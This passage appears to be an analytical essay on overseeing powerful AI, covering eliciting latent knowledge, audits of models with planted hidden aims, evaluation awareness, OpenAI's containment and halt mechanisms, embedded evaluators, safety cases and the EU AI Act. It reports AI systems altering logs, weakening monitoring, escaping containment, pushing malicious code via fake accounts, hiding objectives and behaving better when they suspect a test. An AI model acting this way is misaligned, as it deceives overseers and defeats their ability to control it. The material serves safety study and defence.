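To extract that knowledge, the developers add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train the reporter on easy cases, in which a weaker AI runs the vault and people can tell what happened.

This training could produce at least two very different reporters. One, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, finds whatever the predictor uses to represent the diamond's position and puts that into words. The other, the human simulator, predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the actions and gives that as its answer.

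| What happens in the vault | What people conclude | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | It is there | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | It is gone | No | No |
| A thief takes it after clumsily covering the lens | It is gone | No | No |
| A thief takes it after tampering that nobody can detect | It is there | No | Yes |

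The reporters differ only in the last row, where people would supply the wrong label. Both reporters match the label on every case that people can label correctly, so those labels can't steer training toward the honest one. Labeling mistakes favor the human simulator. If people mislabel 1 case in 100, the human simulator copies the mistakes and matches every label, while the direct translator matches only 99 percent.

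The engineers would have the same difficulty if they trained the system to answer questions about controllers. They could check its answers about small designs that they understand. A system that had learned to say what engineers would conclude would answer all of these questions correctly. If they then asked whether the forty-page design opens a new way out, it would say no because the engineers would not find one.

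### Remedies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues test ideas by playing a game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker tries to describe a situation, however unlikely, in which the method would still produce a dishonest reporter.

One proposal is to have a trusted person run the vault and try to fool other people. Because this person knows what happened, they can correctly label cases that an observer would get wrong. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The person running the vault exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer would give the wrong answer here and receive a lower score.

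The breaker answers with a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer who checks for all hundred weaknesses. This reporter matches every label but fails when the AI uses an attack that nobody could have thought of. Christiano and colleagues suggest an attack that uses a fact about transistors unknown to humans to corrupt a computer's memory under conditions that look harmless. The operators have similar reason to worry about an argument on signal timing that no engineer can follow.

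The builder next proposes AI assistants that teach people enough to understand such attacks. Debate might be one way to train them, and Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the training works perfectly. But training a network to predict how proteins fold may take much less computation than training one that can also explain the folding to a biologist. In their counterexample, the vault's AI learns in the way that takes less computation, so people can keep up with it only by using far more computation on explanations than the AI's own training took.

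Other proposals involve checking inside the reporter for something that only a human simulator would need. A human simulator needs the finished video, which the predictor works out last, whereas the direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has represented the theft. Developers could therefore reward reporters for answering early in the computation. The breaker imagines a robber who first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond forever, and who will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are sure to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it will be safe is still undecided. A reporter can therefore answer sooner than the direct translator by saying "yes" as soon as either the diamond is sure to be safe or people are sure to think it is.

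Every method in the report failed in some such case. Christiano and colleagues were still hopeful, because several methods made the dishonest reporter's task harder. Christiano gave perhaps a 50 percent chance that a method exists that works in the worst case.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training based only on feedback about an agent's behavior is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. In their example, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The reports do not mention sunshine, so the trainers can't check answers about it directly. An agent that gives its own best guess can earn the same reward in training as one that gives whatever answer the trainers would judge true.

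Under the theorem, such training may produce the wrong agent, but it will not necessarily do so. Friedl and colleagues also identify conditions under which correct feedback does give an agent an incentive to answer honestly. The theorem does not cover training that takes the agent's internal workings into account.

Earlier experiments suggest that those workings can reveal a good deal. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question. The researchers fitted probes, which are simple formulas applied to a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The probes usually recovered the right answer even when the model gave a wrong one. The researchers could confirm this because they knew the right answers, but nobody could make the same check for the new controller.

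*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under oversight of varying quality, telling it how good the oversight is each time, and then asking it, once deployed, for the answer an ideal overseer would approve. This might work, but no trainer can supply examples of ideal oversight. The model has to extrapolate from weaker overseers, and one that simulates human judgment could extrapolate to a somewhat cleverer human rather than to an ideal overseer.

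### When the change alters the instruments

The vault's camera only watches the diamond, whereas a network controller does the guarding and also much of the measuring if it counts blocked messages, raises alarms and sends the signal confirming that the chips have stopped. If the controller's design is bad, the operators could send the halt command and receive that confirmation while the chips kept running.

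According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had tried to alter their own logs and weaken the monitoring of the company's internal work. In these cases, the agents' written reasoning still revealed what they were doing.

Friedl and colleagues use the discovery of Neptune to show how a hidden fact can become visible. Astronomers had inferred that the planet existed from irregularities in Uranus's orbit, and in 1846 Johann Galle pointed a telescope at the right part of the sky and saw it. The operators can also add instruments. A splitter in the outgoing fiber could copy every pulse of light to a recorder that the system did not design and cannot reach. A power meter would show whether the chips had really stopped, because idle chips draw much less power.

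The engineers should install such instruments while the old controller is still running, and send a known message through to check that the recorder picks it up. They could then use the same equipment to compare the two controllers. If, according to the forty pages, the new controller also needs new monitors, the operators should treat that as a separate request, because replacing both at once would prevent this comparison.

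A recorder on the fiber won't detect a radio signal, though, and a system that knows about every instrument can plan around all of them. The operators could keep some instruments secret. They would also like to know whether the system would look for a way around the instruments.

### Auditing a model for a hidden aim

Researchers plant an aim in a model to test whether people can uncover it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model the objective of earning high scores by exploiting flaws in how its training rewarded it, and trained the model to conceal this. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model with a range of auditing tools, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

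This result was encouraging, but three successes among four teams are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 20 to 99 percent. In another exercise that year, auditors who could see only a model's inputs and outputs failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming on tests.

Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator in place of human teams so they could repeat the audits many times. They planted one of 14 behaviors in each of 56 models and trained all of them not to confess. Some models subtly favored Russia's interests when discussing policy. Others gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. The behavior closest to what the operators fear was leaving loopholes in code meant to score other AI systems.

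The investigator, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its behavior. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, 35.5 percent of audits succeeded. The most effective tool raised this to 58 percent. With this tool, another model wrote many varied openings, and the audited model continued them as plain text instead of replying as an assistant.

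The 58 percent figure is probably due in large part to how the researchers planted the behaviors. Half of the models had learned their behavior from documents describing it, and having a model continue plain text is a good way to make it reproduce such documents. In one group of these models, the tool succeeded 86.6 percent of the time. If a harmful aim emerged by accident in training, there might be no documents describing it. The models that were hardest to audit had learned from examples of the behavior and had received the more effective kind of training against confession. Audits of these models succeeded only 22.2 percent of the time on average, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

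Tools that examine or alter a model's activations helped less than one might hope. On the easiest models they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent, but on models with the more effective training against confession they lowered it by more than three points. One tool, which pushed the activations in a direction associated with honest answers, reduced overall success to 22.3 percent, partly because models then admitted to faults they did not have and the investigator followed these false leads. Operators should therefore be careful even with a confession.

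For some behaviors, the right tool made a large difference. In one model with a bias against AI regulation, the investigator found the bias in 1 of 16 audits using conversation alone, and in 14 of 16 when it could also use an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. So an auditor who has found nothing will usually learn more from a new tool than from repeating the same audit.

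An audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a system is safe. If the operators start out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that their system has a dangerous hidden aim, a clean audit lowers that estimate to about 4.5 percent at a success rate of 58 percent, and only to 8 percent at a success rate of 22.2 percent. Both are far above the 0.1 percent they may need. Even these figures are too favorable, because the investigator always made ten guesses and would have made ten about a model with no hidden aim. Someone would then have to rule out each guess, although Sheshadri and colleagues found that checking a guess was much easier than coming up with the right one.

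Real aims may be harder to find than planted ones, because the brief, narrow training used to plant an aim tends to leave clear traces in a model's activations. But Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a more capable investigator would probably make better use of the same tools.

### Turning activations into words

In May 2026, Anthropic reported results from a tool called a natural language autoencoder, which consists of two language models. The first turns an activation, a long list of numbers, into a short text. The second tries to reconstruct the numbers from this text alone. Training rewards the pair for a close match, so the text has to contain much of the information in the activation. No person has to find the text convincing, which removes one of the pressures that could produce a human simulator.

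The technology site Noqta reports that AI investigators with this tool identified the hidden motives of a deliberately misaligned model 12 to 15 percent of the time, compared with less than 3 percent for other methods. This is a large improvement, but the investigators still missed the motive in at least 85 percent of attempts.

The texts can also be wrong. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that nothing in the training forces them to be faithful, and questions how much a good reconstruction reveals about any single claim in the text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds that the first model is a full language model and can infer more than the activation contains. Given activations from a system working on a safety device, it might write that the system wants to keep the halt command working, because a reader would expect that.

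Activations can nevertheless provide evidence that behavior does not. In tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic says its analyses of the model's internal workings indicate that the model was aware these actions were transgressive as it took them. Someone watching only the actions could not have distinguished this awareness from carelessness. If the operators found a flaw in the new controller, they would badly want to know whether the system had been aware of it.

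### Models that recognize a test

Anthropic's tool also picked up signs that its models knew they were in a test without saying so. These signs appeared in 16 percent of cases in a test of whether Claude would do things like delete important files, and on 26 percent of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, but in less than 1 percent of real conversations.

Other models can also distinguish tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) fitted probes to the activations of several models as they read test prompts and prompts from real users. Given one random prompt of each kind, the probes ranked the test prompt higher more than 70 percent of the time in every model, compared with 50 percent for guessing, though the models seldom mentioned being tested. The probes may be detecting differences in style rather than anything like a belief. *A Model Organism for Studying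 Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) evaluates such methods on a model that produces a known marker when it treats a prompt as a test, and checks whether they can detect this from the activations alone.

Recent models consider the possibility that they are being tested much more openly. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2026, gives results from the institute's tests of models before release. In one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96 percent of runs, according to 凤凰网. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered this in about 29 percent of transcripts, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The two figures come from different tests, so the size of the increase is uncertain.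 AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some of them faster than expected.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing its behavior. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complained that Anthropic had published little about whether such awareness changes behavior. In 43 percent of Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, a judge model concluded from the activations that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. But the published results don't show whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

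A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The line reduced cheating from 34 to 7 percent in Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, but only from 57 to 53 percent in the previous version, Fable 5.1. The work took a few days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds more widely, a test that the newer model recognizes could understate its cheating by a factor of about five.

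### How much good conduct should count

Anthropic's assessments make a case that people can measure a model's intentions well enough to act on the results. After Mythos Preview broke rules in tests, the company was "fairly confident" that the model had been trying to complete users' tasks by unwanted means and had no unrelated hidden goal, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The argument draws on tests, experience with earlier models, and what Anthropic knows about its training processes, so a model that could fool the tests would not thereby refute the rest of it.

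The same document lists as a limitation that models may be aware of being tested more often than Anthropic believes. The company is also judging its own product. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its next models raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. In one such incident, during a UK test, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to accept malicious code. Newer models behaved better when the testers repeated the scenario, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

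Testing can still be useful despite the figure of 96 percent. A misaligned system might behave well whenever it considers that it may be in a test, and misbehave half the time when it does not. It would then misbehave in 2 percent of runs, and a hundred runs would have about an 87 percent chance (1 − 0.98^100) of exposing it. This assumes that the runs in which it suspects nothing are a random sample. If it always becomes suspicious when the stakes are high, as they are in a request to redesign its own containment, those runs will all involve trivial matters, and any number of them could show no misbehavior.

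It therefore makes sense to give bad results much more weight than good ones. If an audit finds a plan to get around the halt command, the operators should refuse the controller even if they are not sure the reading is accurate, because a false alarm would only delay them. A clean audit is a reason to keep working with the system, but it can't make up for a check that the design itself has not passed.

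If a system behaves well because it always suspects a test, its good behavior would last only as long as it remained uncertain. A controller that handled all the system's traffic and reported to the operators on its behalf could help it find out when nobody was watching.

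## How OpenAI decides on containment after the 2026 incidents

A company that can't be sure what its models intend still needs someone to approve each barrier that confines them. OpenAI had to rethink its barriers twice in 2026, first after its models got past containment in July and compromised some of its own systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and again after a research model gained limited internet access in September. Outsiders can partly work out who approves containment at OpenAI, and on what evidence, from the decisions it has published since.

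OpenAI first slowed its model development. In August it announced that it had suspended reinforcement learning on its newest model for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's concern to the July incident and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models while it looked for the cause of the second incident and added blocks in two independent layers, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The article summarizes OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 18 statement on how the company handles models from training to release.

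An 11-day pause does little harm compared with a lasting loss of control, and a company can end it at any time. It is harder to decide when the repaired containment is good enough to start again. The data center's operators could also switch their system off until they had dealt with the leak, but they would still need a repair, and so far only the system has proposed one.

### A halt that works by withholding permission

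OpenAI now trains its most capable models without live internet access. 日本時事新聞 describes three barriers: a sandbox that restricts what a model may do, a virtual machine that separates its work from the computer underneath, and a boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, it automatically stops the job and alerts security staff.

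OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The system acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if researchers haven't built a stop function into a program. Output also stops if the system itself fails. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay, which arises because machines store the result of an earlier permission check.

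The network controller in the data center carries a halt command to the chips, so if it loses the command, the chips keep running. If the chips instead needed fresh permission every few seconds, a faulty controller would be more likely to stop them by accident than to leave them running. A misaligned designer could still build a controller that supplied false permissions. To prevent this, the operators could timestamp each permission and sign it with a secret key that the controller does not hold. The controller could then block permissions but not forge them or reuse old ones. The chips would have to check the signatures themselves, using circuits that the requesting system had not designed.

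The 35 seconds start only after someone decides to stop a job. In September, OpenAI's monitoring flagged the model's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the work. A faster switch doesn't shorten the time people spend deciding. The automatic stop does, but only for the kind of event its designers anticipated, and a controller that leaked data through its power use would probably not trigger it.

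### Who approves the next stage

OpenAI divides a model's life into three stages and relies on different protections in each:

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, inside containment | Containment and monitoring |
| Staff use | Employees, in their ordinary work | The model's own alignment, classifiers that block dangerous actions, and monitoring |
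| Release | Customers and the public | Alignment, classifiers, and investigation after the fact |

A model must pass a safety review, which covers both the model and its safeguards, before it moves to the next stage. If the evidence falls short of OpenAI's standard, the company can stop training or withhold the release. An internal Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage, and the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. The Advisory Group also decides whether to make an incident public when staff disagree.

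The move from research to staff use is the most relevant one for the network controller. OpenAI says it can't currently rely on alignment alone to prevent harm, so it keeps research models contained. A model in staff use can reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure, which OpenAI calls a major change in risk. Before allowing this, the company tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions, and replays records of past coding work to see how it tends to behave. These tests are limited because a model may recognize them.

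A model with access to source code could propose a change to containment as one edit among hundreds, and an engineer could approve it along with the rest. OpenAI expects employees who use Codex, its coding tool, to run an automatic reviewer that sends risky actions back to them. This will catch some bad changes, but the employee who then decides may have stopped reading such requests closely. Reviews that take place when a model moves to a new stage may also miss changes made to containment between those reviews. The operators would do well to review every change to containment separately, however small it looks.

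### Models that test their own containment

OpenAI continually has its strongest models work in groups to try to reach the internet or break through the containment barriers. There is a good case for this because containment has to withstand an attacker as capable as the model inside it, and human testers may no longer be that capable. Staff can also recognize a success without understanding how the models achieved it, since a message from inside that arrives on an outside machine shows there is a way out.

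A failed attempt is weaker evidence because the models may have lacked the skill to find a vulnerability, or may have found one and not reported it.

Engineers can estimate how many holes remain by having two teams search separately. Suppose the first team finds 20 holes and the second finds 15, of which 10 are on the first team's list. The second team found half of the holes the first team found, so its 15 are probably about half of the total, which would be about 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain. This works only if the teams search independently. If both consist of copies of one model, they might find the same 20 holes and miss the same 10, and the engineers would estimate that none were left. The estimate would also miss any hole that every copy concealed.

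One of the teams should therefore be different in kind from the others, such as human specialists or models from another developer. OpenAI has some outside help of this sort. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a company statement about a recent exercise with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, to stress-test OpenAI's monitors. The statement also mentions preliminary plans for another exercise.

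A model that has spent weeks testing the containment barriers will know a good deal about them, though Babcock and colleagues wanted to keep a contained system from learning what its tripwires were. OpenAI can limit the damage by keeping records of these tests out of the training data for later models, and by ensuring that the models that run the tests keep no memory of them.

Independence depends even more on who writes and tests the repair after a model finds a hole. If staff confirm the hole and write the repair, they understand the change, and the model has contributed only the discovery. If the model also writes the repair, staff face the operators' problem on a smaller scale. If it tests the repair as well, staff have no independent evidence about the hole, the repair or the test result. 日本時事新聞 reports the testing but not who turns the findings into changes, who checks those changes,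 or whether models write any of them.

That account includes no case of staff adopting a containment change that an AI requested and they did not understand. Google's adoption of AlphaEvolve's circuit isn't such a case either, because the circuit was a simple rewrite unrelated to containment. Neither example shows whether staff at some company have already made such a change.

### Putting the argument in writing

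OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which other safety-critical industries already use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a defensible, structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

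The author of a safety case typically starts with one main claim, breaks it into narrower claims and attaches evidence to each. For the network controller, the main claim might be that installing it leaves containment and shutdown no weaker than before. The narrower claims could be:

1. The new controller blocks everything that the old one blocked. The evidence is a formal proof.
2. The chips stop when the operators order it. The evidence is a proof about the design and a trial in which a separate meter shows the power draw falling.
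3. The finished chip matches the design. The evidence is an inspection of samples from the batch.
4. The operators can put the old controller back within an hour. The evidence is a drill in which they do so.
5. The design has no harmful effect through signal timing. The only evidence is the system's own argument.

Reviewers can quickly see that the fifth claim depends on trusting the system, which they might miss in forty pages of continuous reasoning. They can then ask for a test of that claim or a design that doesn't need it. But a safety case can leave out the same things that a specification can.

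A manufacturer's safety case is useful partly because outsiders examine it. If the requesting system wrote the safety case for its own controller, it would choose the claims, and engineers might find good evidence for each one without noticing that an important claim was missing. The operators should write the list of claims themselves and let the system supply evidence only where they can check it.

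OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability adds new complexity. It has written some, since one outside group has permission to read them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (October 2024) urged governments to encourage companies to write and share safety cases and to help third parties learn to review them.

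### Outsiders inside the building

OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to let outside evaluators work on their premises. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only finished models misses much of the danger. Some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, and many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems covertly work against their developers, has an interest in this conclusion because it sought the role of embedded evaluator. But the argument applies well to the network controller, because an outsider who tested it just before its release would learn nothing about how engineers had approved its hardware months earlier.

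In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like" access for a team from METR, which will publish the results of its risk assessments. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups. Their subjects and terms differ a good deal:

| Evaluator | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models | Anthropic can require some redactions |
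| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior during the largest reinforcement learning run, and later the monitors | The first phase covers one run |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; restrictions on publishing what employees say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The company's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication about internal-only models |
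| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

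METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the first major assessment under this arrangement. The evaluators could freely state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and did so with a table of what it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing but, like Hardwig's layperson, have to rely on METR's judgment of it.

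OpenAI's terms are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends, decides on each request for further access, and can ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce takes no payment, keeps editorial control, and can report which requests OpenAI refused. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will receive Transluce's findings without redactions.

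The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limitation for containment, because a request for a new controller could easily come from a research model that the company never plans to release. If Transluce found such a request during its work, the committee could learn of it, but the public could not learn of it from Transluce's report.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes work that is closer to what the operators fear, because its six staff will investigate whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that control them or their successors. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. The evaluators can publish something they learned in conversation with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm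 it, they can disclose the refusal. OpenAI's protocols also include disclosure periods that can delay publication. A delay is reasonable when a report describes a vulnerability that staff have not yet fixed, since publishing it early would help attackers.

Critics think OpenAI has delivered less than the employee-like access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Von Arx values conversations with staff because "they help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the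 relationships to deepen. Mowshowitz agrees that the terms fall short of the pledge, but welcomes the program because nobody forced OpenAI to start it.

For a containment change, the objection about employees is probably the strongest. An evaluator could learn from the design file what the engineers had installed, but would have to ask them whether they had understood it, preferably without a manager choosing who answers. An engineer who had approved forty pages without following them might admit it in conversation but probably wouldn't write it in the safety case.

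Evaluators also need some influence over the decisions that follow their findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little effect on decisions. Transluce can take disagreements about its terms to OpenAI's executives and the board committee, but its published terms give it no power to block a decision. A report published months after operators installed a bad controller might explain how they lost the ability to shut the system down, but not help them regain it.

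### What the law asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the best-known legal duty of human oversight. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation
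- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or override that output
- stop the system with a button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

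Even when it applies, Article 14 would probably not cover the controller request. High-risk systems are either used for listed purposes, which include hiring, policing and the safety of critical infrastructure, or serve as safety components of products such as medical devices. A general-purpose model that designs a network controller for its own data center does not obviously belong to either group. The Act also exempts research, testing and development on a model before a company puts it on the market or into service, and much of OpenAI's containment operates during that period.

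If the system did count as high-risk, its overseers would have to understand its capacities and limitations, but Article 14 does not require them to understand every design it produces. They could know that the system is often wrong about signal timing, install its controller anyway, and still meet that requirement. The duty to be able to stop the system would protect them better, since a controller without a working halt command would breach it. A change that affected compliance in a way the original assessment had not foreseen would also require a new assessment. For most uses on the list, however, the provider carries out that assessment itself, so it might not involve anyone who understood the design better than the company's own engineers.

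In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) note that the Act requires a means of deactivation, whose practical value they consider debatable, but does not address the risk that a system escapes human control. They argue that international law already obliges states to act on that risk under the precautionary principle, by which governments should not wait for scientific certainty before preventing serious and possibly irreversible harm. The principle supports caution about a controller that nobody could later remove, but it doesn't settle the operators' choice, because data lost through the existing leak would be just as hard to recover.

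Rules for developers of general-purpose models address the problem more directly. Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, developers of the most capable models should assess and reduce the risk of loss of control. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover their internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced a framework that relates its practices to both sets of rules and covers loss of control.

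These rules let the company decide most of the content. Neither requires an engineer to understand a containment change before approving it, or gives an outsider the right to refuse one. But California also requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes. If a company's framework promised never to let a model design its own halt mechanism, the company would have a legal reason, as well as a technical one, to reject the controller.
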